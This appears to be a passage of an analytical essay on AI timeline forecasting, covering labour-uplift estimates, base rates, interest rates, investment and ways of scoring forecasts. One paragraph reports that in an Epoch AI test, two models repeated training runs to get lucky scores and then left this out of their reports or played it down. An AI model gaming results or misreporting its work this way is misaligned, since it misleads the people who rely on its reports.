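| Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
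| Anthropic staff's reports of their own labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date is the hardest to trust. The modellers got it by keeping only the few simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold, then looking at what happened next in those. This is the right procedure if the model is sound and reality has followed one of its rarer paths. But when an event happens that a model rated very unlikely, that is also evidence against the model. If a reader was 80% confident in the model, and a rival model gave the event a 30% chance, the reader's confidence should fall to about 35% once the event happens. Filtering the runs omits this update and keeps the model's structure despite its poor prediction.

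When the modellers also required an AI-driven speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the histories that passed the filter had slower growth, which made the forecast slower. The simpler extrapolations have the advantage of not depending on the full model, but most of them rely on figures from one company over about a year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically. The models show the same sensitivity, so any forecast that rests on a single year's acceleration should be made with less confidence.

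### How much labour a doubling implies

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a company whose progress has doubled must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. When she wrote it, she worked at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, and she had not seen the unredacted evidence.

Her calculation has two steps. The first converts a speedup in the growth of effective compute into a speedup in algorithmic progress. Suppose that training computation and better algorithms each contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four and training computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, three times as much as before. If algorithms had initially contributed twice as much as computation, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow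 for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share in it.

The other step is from algorithms to labour. Researchers find better algorithms by having ideas and testing them, so progress depends on both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of each:

rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √experiments

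If experiments stay on their old trend, doubling the rate takes four times as much labour and tripling it takes nine times as much, which gives Cotra's range of 4 to 9.

The calculation is sensitive to the assumption of equal importance. Going 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and 21 times the labour if the exponent were 0.3. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic did not give its researchers unusually many chips for experiments.

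| Speedup in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, experiments on trend | Labour needed, twice the trend in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 | 6.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 3 | 9 times | 4.5 times |

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that experiments probably grew faster than before. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experiments. If Tadepalli is right, AI's help explains less of the acceleration, and the modellers' figure of 1.7 is too high.

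Cotra argues that the labour uplift must now be larger than 4 to 9. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so a company needs ever more labour to maintain its new speed, and its human staff are growing no faster than before. She guesses the uplift is about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, and compares it to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. She adds that if the speedup keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

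The polls are weak support for such a large number. Staff answered them with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Tadepalli at first accepted an uplift of 7, then calculated that, on his assumptions, it would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli converts this into a labour uplift of only 1.3.

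Both conversions seem to assume that a team must be four times as large to work twice as fast. An uplift of 7 is then equivalent to a 49-fold difference in headcount, which gives the 98% figure. If output rose in proportion to headcount, the figure would be 86%. The OpenAI question also compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so the 1.3 excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave. The true uplift could well be far from both 1.3 and 12, so a forecast that depends on it being near 10 is poorly supported.

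### Whether AI can do the research alone

AI can provide a large labour uplift even if it cannot do research by itself, because people may still supply the ideas and check the results. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do research unaided (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method that would do as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this technique. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

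Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' reports were misleading too. Both had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their working shows that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. A research team using such models would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the models saved.

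Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, so Epoch AI could test whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 also fell short when given the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

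This result conflicts with one part of the filtered AI Futures Model's median run, in which AI had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. A median researcher might also have failed Epoch AI's test, since most ideas in machine learning don't work and the human method was published because it worked. The test covers a single discovery, and Anthropic's unreleased models may have been better than the ones Epoch AI used. Still, a researcher with ordinary taste would be very unlikely to rerun a useless method in the hope of a lucky score. The test is better evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not replace researchers than that their successors in 2027 will be unable to. Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

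### From AI researcher to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that outdoes experts in every field as one more stage of AI research. Tadepalli objects that many people with long timelines dispute this, because they expect progress in other fields to depend on data from those fields, which automated researchers cannot produce through reasoning alone. METR's assessment covers only the automation of AI research, so it gives people who hold this view no reason to abandon it. The modellers' earlier date for a superhuman researcher is therefore better supported than their earlier date for superintelligence.

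Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence. If AI's help with research had become decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have extended their lead. Instead, Google's Gemini 4 models caught up on public benchmarks, although Google's published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. But the leaders may be holding back their best models, in which case the public scores understate their lead.

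Outsiders can currently do little to settle these questions. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential models of AI development as rigorously as others test climate models and economic projections, by challenging their core assumptions and comparing their predictions with outcomes. The AI Futures Project has made such testing possible by publishing its code, parameters and failures, but its largest revision rests on an assessment by METR that outsiders cannot fully check.

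## Base rates and market prices as checks on expert opinion

The latest models of AI development depend on figures from a few companies and on the judgement of AI experts. To check these models without asking experts for a date, a forecaster can compare them with how often similar projects have succeeded or with market prices, which reflect what investors expect.

### Laplace's rule

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. On the stricter definitions, nobody has built AGI, so its base rate is zero. Taken literally, that would mean nobody ever will. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way around this problem while asking how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far.

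Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The chance of n failures in a row is then the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all those values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). If n trials have already failed, the chance that the next m will fail too is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which leaves the chance of at least one success as:

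P = m/(n + m + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI to 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. The cumulative chance does not reach 50% until 2097.

But far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Suppose that a trial is a year's work by one researcher, and that the number of researchers grows by 10% a year. The next ten years will then contain about 1.6 times as much work as the previous seventy. With so many trials, the 1 in the formula no longer matters, and the chance of success is 1.6/2.6, or about 61%. With 5% annual growth the chance would be 39%, and with 20% it would be 84%.

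Someone who thinks the easiest discoveries come first could instead treat each 1% increase in total research so far as a trial. If the count starts after the first year of research, there have been about 900 such increases, and the next decade will bring about 96 more. The chance then falls back to about 10%.

All three calculations use the same rule and the same history, and differ only in what they count as an attempt. This is a form of the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the data alone cannot show which class to use. The choice between researcher-years and percentage increases depends on whether research has diminishing returns, which is one of the questions on which models of AI development already differ.

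### Davidson's attempt to choose a better prior

Laplace's rule also starts from an implausibly high probability. Before any research had begun, it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving in the first ten. Seventy years without AGI have removed most of that excess, but a forecaster who had started from a more sensible probability would now give a lower estimate.

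*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the fullest attempt to deal with both problems. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and learns each year only how much work and computing power went into AI and whether AGI exists yet. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He replaces Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first trial with a smaller chance, 1/N. In the version he mostly uses, the chance of success within the next m trials, after n failures, is m/(N + n + m − 1), which matches Laplace's rule when N is 2.

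To choose N, he considers four reference classes, with a trial defined as a calendar year.

| Reference class | Evidence or assumption | Chance of AGI in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years; failures are missing from the list | About 1 in 300, on a cautious reading |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1 in 130 |
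| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | About ten, with fewer than one success expected in two decades | Below 1 in 100 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 solved each year | About 1 in 170 |

Davidson settles on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant, because proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI. A base rate can also go out of date. This one was measured when only people were working on the conjectures, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems.

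If each year counts as a trial and N is 300, the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026 is 2.6%, compared with 12% under Laplace's rule. Davidson's own figures, estimated at the end of 2020, are for arrival by the end of 2036. He also counts trials as 1% increases in total researcher-years and, separately, in the computation used for the largest training run.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
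|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He then combines the three measures, assigns some probability to AGI being impossible, and gives less weight to any version that predicted AGI before 2020. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and a 20% chance by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

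If the estimated annual chance of achieving AGI started at 1 in 300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1 in 370. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1% chance in the coming decade therefore cannot justify that figure mainly by pointing to past failures. The sceptic must have thought from the beginning that the project would probably take many centuries.

Davidson admitted that his inputs were highly subjective and that someone else using the same method would get different results. He suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, to see whether its probabilities are well calibrated, but he had not done so. Until somebody does, it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions a very low or very high forecast needs.

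### What progress since 2021 does to the prior

Davidson deliberately gave the person in isolation no knowledge of what AI systems can do, so that forecasters would have a starting point to adjust. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, the central estimate for 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6%.

A forecaster can adjust this figure with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it will not. A probability of 4.6% is odds of about 1 to 21. If the progress of the past few years is three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it does not, the probability rises to 13%. It rises to 33% if the progress is ten times as likely, and to 59% if it is thirty times as likely.

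Davidson's prior can be used to check expert forecasts. The combined forecast of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 implies about a 30% chance of HLMI by 2036. To get from Davidson's prior to 30%, they would need evidence that is about nine times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. To get to an even chance, the evidence would have to be about 21 times as likely.

A likelihood ratio well above one is easy to defend. AI has matched professional forecasters and solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and we would very probably see such progress by now if AGI were going to arrive by 2036. It is harder to say how likely the same progress would be if AGI were not going to arrive by then. People who think that machines are merely good at problems with checkable answers would say it is quite likely, and their ratio might be three. The base rate cannot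 settle that disagreement, but it makes a forecast of 1% by 2036 hard to maintain unless the forecaster both starts near the bottom of Davidson's range and barely updates on recent progress.

Some of the inputs have also changed. Davidson's cautious assumption was that the largest training run in 2036 would use $100 million of computing power, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Replacing the cautious figure with Davidson's aggressive one, $100 billion, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 13% on one central set of assumptions. But rapid growth in spending affects the estimate less than any reasonable view of what the resulting systems can do.

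### Why AI should affect interest rates

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, which gives them a reason to be careful that survey respondents lack. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, should reveal whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either expectation should make lenders scarcer and raise the real rate.

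The standard rule is:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures how much people prefer having things now rather than later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. A risk of extinction raises the rate in the same way as a higher ρ. With ordinary growth of 2% and a 5% chance of extinction every year, the rate would be about 8%.

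In the January 2023 post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly wrong. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates. Thirty-year inflation-linked US government bonds have recently yielded about 2.7%, close to what the rule gives for ordinary growth.

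Low rates are much better evidence against a confident expectation of transformative AI than against a modest probability of it. Suppose investors expect growth of 2% for ten years, and then see some chance that it will jump to 10% for the next twenty. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the real yield on a thirty-year bond that makes a single payment at the end would be:

| Chance of the boom | Thirty-year real yield |
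|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 10% chance of the boom barely affects the yield. If the boom happens, bondholders will be so rich that the payment hardly matters to them, so they value the bond mainly for its worth if there is no boom. A small error in estimating people's impatience, ρ, would hide the effect, since lowering ρ from 1% to 0.5% cuts every yield in the table by half a percentage point.

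The historical evidence supports the rule, but only for ordinary growth. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that a June 2026 version of the paper by Chow and colleagues finds higher medium-term real rates in countries where people expected faster growth, and in countries where growth was in fact faster. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The data can't show what happens when investors expect machines that can do most work to raise growth to 10% a year, because investors in these countries never expected that.

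Whether growth raises interest rates may depend on the kind of growth as well as its speed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Some growth lets people buy more of what they already have, and some brings new products. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a strong reason to save for it, however rich they expect to be. If AI mostly creates products worth saving for, it could speed up growth without raising interest rates.

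### How bonds have responded to new models

Andrews and Farboodi looked at changes in interest rates instead of their level, so they didn't need to know how impatient people are. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the simple theory, long-term yields should have risen if investors took the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger.

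Yields fell, at some maturities by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points, and the fall lasted about six weeks. Most of the movement began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models. Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with yield changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. For a window of fifteen trading days on each side, and after a correction for testing many bonds, a result this extreme would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For thirty days on each side, the figure was 13%, which is too high to rule out chance.

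They also divided the releases by whether Metaculus's median date for AGI moved earlier or later around each one. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected AGI sooner. The fall around the other 13 was small and could easily have been chance. This makes coincidence less likely, because unrelated economic news would have had to arrive mainly alongside the more impressive models. The split is imperfect, though, because some of the 13 releases that seemed disappointing still slightly raised Metaculus's probability of human-level AI before 2040.

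Caution is also warranted because the 2025 releases came so close together that their windows overlap, and because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The results kept the same direction when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three dates, though dropping some combinations made them statistically insignificant. Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more around the releases than around random dates, which is odd because Nvidia sells chips to several AI companies, and one would expect news important enough to move government bonds to move its shares too.

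Taken literally, the simple theory implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth, or less worried about extinction, each time a model came out. An average release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, and thirty releases would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. It is hard to believe that GPT-5 made investors expect lower growth. Andrews and Farboodi agree that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

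If a model by the economist Caleb Maresca is right, low interest rates are not evidence against transformative AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his paper, in which AI automates most work and the gains go largely to people who own risky assets such as shares. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to lose income even as the economy booms, so they save more.

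Daniel Björkegren's follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), offers some indirect support for Maresca's explanation. It separates closed models from open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. According to Andrews and Farboodi, he found that yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. This result would fit Maresca's explanation if open models spread the gains more widely, but other differences between the companies or the dates could also account for it.

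Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 article by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, notes that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower the yield on US debt by about 0.7 points if investors fully priced it in. Across the releases they considered, yields fell by an average of 0.09 points over fifteen days, which on their figures would require investors to expect only about 0.013 points of extra annual growth. That is far easier to believe than the large pessimism that the simple theory implies. However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

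The bond studies are fairly good evidence that investors think AI matters for the whole economy, but poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, because economists do not yet agree on whether good news about AI should raise or lower interest rates. The original inference from low rates to long timelines is therefore weaker than it seemed in 2023.

### Investment as an implicit forecast

Companies that build data centres are also betting on the future of AI. Sarma and colleagues call capital investment a set of "informed bets by actors with skin in the game", and count it among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, the paper estimates that this will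 rise to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of all private fixed investment in the United States.

Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their spending, and infer from that spending what the companies must expect. In their model, a boom makes each data centre more productive, so companies build more until another one would earn only the normal return. The amount they build therefore indicates how large the boom is. Wachter and Wachter find that the projected spending implies a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

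That figure is for one sector, so it does not directly contradict the economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower estimate, reported by Windfall Trust, that AI will add about 0.7 percentage points to productivity over a decade. It does not give a date for AGI either. Wachter and Wachter also consider a scenario with a 50% chance of another such boom in each of two years, which gives a 25% chance of two more booms. But they chose 50% to express ignorance, and the investment figures do not show that companies believe the chance is 50%.

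The calculation assumes that companies invest because they expect AI to make them more productive, but competition could produce much the same spending. Suppose the directors of a company worth $2 trillion see a 10% chance that a rival with better AI will destroy its business. Spending up to $200 billion to remove that risk is reasonable. Each rival may reason in the same way, and together they can build far more data centres than any of them thinks the market needs. Directors who invest this heavily may therefore take a large change seriously without thinking it likely.

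The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that these companies' capital expenditure clearly reflects the AI boom, but that its level is hard to interpret because it includes investment outside AI. The companies also increasingly lease data centres, so the headline figures may omit part of what they are building.

Investors can also be right about a technology and wrong about its timing. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid vast amounts of fibre-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to soar. It did, but too late to save several of them from bankruptcy. AI companies have less room for that mistake, because chips lose much of their value within a few years, while cable can stay useful for decades. A company that buys hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips must expect customers to pay for them soon. So far customers have, and revenue has grown faster than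 most forecasters expected. But the investment could be profitable even if AGI were decades away, because customers might be paying for better versions of the coding assistants and chatbots they already use.

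## How to judge forecasts that cannot be checked yet

Market prices and base rates can make a forecast more or less plausible, but they cannot show whether it is correct. A forecast about 2050 cannot be checked for decades, and if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it. Some critics conclude that governments should ignore such forecasts. Other researchers have studied how accurate long-range forecasts were in other fields, and have devised ways to reward good forecasting without waiting for the outcome.

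### The case for ignoring the numbers

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the most thorough case against these numbers. It addresses the probability that AI will cause human extinction, not when superhuman AI will arrive, and objects only to using that probability in public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from openly releasing AI models, owes those people a justification, and that a number alone isn't one. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence before acting on it.

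They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

People usually estimate a risk from past cases, as an insurer does when it uses the accidents of similar drivers to estimate a driver's risk. For AI, the suggested comparisons include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but would describe present systems, not the future ones people fear.

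A forecaster can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory of AI. Calculations based on the brain's computing power, such as Cotra's, rest on much shakier assumptions and do not cover loss of control.

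The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found ordinary speculation, with no quantitative models behind it.

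Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record is not enough to justify a probability the forecaster cannot explain, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and exaggerating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always states the true probability, and the other does the same except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score, a judge would need about a trillion forecasts from each under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalises very confident mistakes more heavily.

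Those numbers are so large only because the two people answer different questions, so luck can outweigh the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough, and only about 800 of those would need to have a true probability below 1%. Checking calibration directly takes even fewer questions. If somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% was probably too high, because if it were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none. Exaggeration of rare risks can therefore be detected in principle, but nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble extinction from AI, so the objection depends on whether skill carries over from other subjects.

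Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of the logarithmic score. This score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think an uncertain forecaster will choose a number near the top of the plausible range to be safe. But choosing a number near the top is not necessarily a bias. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be one in a million or 10% should say about 5%, the average of the two, because that is the right figure for placing a bet or buying insurance.

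### Replies to the objection

In the main reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, points out that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Calling a risk "negligible", for example, is a vaguer estimate than a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about an event they consider too uncertain to forecast.

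A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which recommends policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible. If nobody knows the risk, the reader asked, shouldn't policies also be beneficial if it is high? The essay's answer is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a political principle, not a finding about forecasts, and people who think governments have an equally strong duty to protect the public will put the burden elsewhere.

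Hickman also argues that a number is useful because people can watch it change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. This is a good example of useful forecasting, but those forecasters had new evidence every week and an answer within three months, and people forecasting extinction from AI have neither.

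Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that 3% and 0.38% are not measurements. A policy that makes sense at one figure but not the other needs more support than either group of forecasters can give it. The objection applies less to the arrival of superhuman AI, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can build a relevant record by predicting AI milestones. But they warn that the milestones are often too easy. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and they agreed with that figure only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams.

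### Long-range forecasts in other fields

Long-range forecasts about AI would deserve more trust if people had often predicted other things well decades ahead. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn very little from them. Many were too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Other forecasts were precise but hard to check, such as one from 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and without that nobody can judge their calibration.

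Muehlhauser then commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but the results were disappointing. According to Open Philanthropy's notes to the review, the study treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast predicted which antennas deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as wrong by thirteen years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

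The same notes correct a popular belief that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. The belief comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts. The experts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 15 percentage points on average for forecasts one or two years ahead, and by about 16 for longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead. Their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones declined more but did not disappear.

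Some of Tetlock's questions had a much later deadline. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted changes to national borders. The table gives the Brier scores for the 25-year forecasts, where lower is better.

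| Method | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing will change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Give every case the true base rate | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat the base rate, even though the base rate was calculated with hindsight. On nuclear weapons, the experts also clearly beat the non-experts. They gave the countries that became nuclear powers an average chance of 72%, compared with the non-experts' 52%, and they gave the countries that didn't a lower chance than the non-experts did. On borders, the experts did no better than the non-experts.

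The result is encouraging but fragile. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' lead depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they describe their questions as easy and drawn from a placid period of history. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could choose only multiples of 10%, so the study cannot measure how well they judge very small risks.

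The study's questions about nuclear war are a closer parallel to superhuman AI, because no one had a series of past cases to learn from. In 1997, experts on nuclear proliferation put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No nuclear weapons were used, so the experts scored better. That ranking depends on a single outcome, because the experts would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73, if nuclear weapons had been used in those ten years. For the next hundred years, the two groups put the chance at 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate hardly changes the long-range forecast.

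### Scoring without an outcome

Some mistakes in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. If the risk of an event is 10% every five years, the risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this rule implies. They may have believed that the risk would fall, but they could also have kept too close to their first estimate. Anyone can check an AI timeline in the same way. The check only finds inconsistencies, so a forecast that passes it may still be wrong.

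A more ambitious method is to score forecasts against other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate, and pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to work out the truth.

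*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose three people win a prize only if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A careless guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. They can win with any of these answers if all three give it. But if they all know that one of them always does the modelling, and expect careful work to produce the same answer, the other two have to do it too in order to win.

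Hard work does not protect the forecasters from an error they all share. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance of some AI milestone by 2035, but nearly everyone believes 10% because they have relied on the same flawed argument. The other group's median is 10%. Four members of this group give the answers below.

| Answer | Reciprocal penalty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.0004 | 0.34 |
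| 10% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 12% | 0.0004 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The only person who is right receives by far the largest penalty. If she realises what the others think, she can improve her score by saying 10% too. In the model Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, so their best answer is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will say 17.5%.

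The best evidence for reciprocal scoring comes from an experiment in which 1,284 people predicted things such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices less than four weeks ahead. Karger and colleagues told one group that their scores would depend on actual outcomes, told a second that their scores would depend on matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and did not score a third. On the main measure of error, in standardised units where lower is better, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against outcomes (medians of −0.52 and −0.53) and better than no scoring (−0.34). On another measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, it did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

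This supports using the method on distant questions less strongly than it seems to, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on what happened, which kept the target close to the truth. Neither group has that incentive on a question about 2100.

Karger and colleagues also used the method in the summer of 2020, when two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters predicted American deaths from Covid, with and without thirteen possible policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, but they predicted too few deaths. Their joint median for 2021 was 110,212, and about 317,000 people died in the first nine months of that year. Their forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was 379,000. Seven of the nineteen forecasters who completed a survey afterwards admitted that they had sometimes reported something other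 than their true belief, though usually something close to it.

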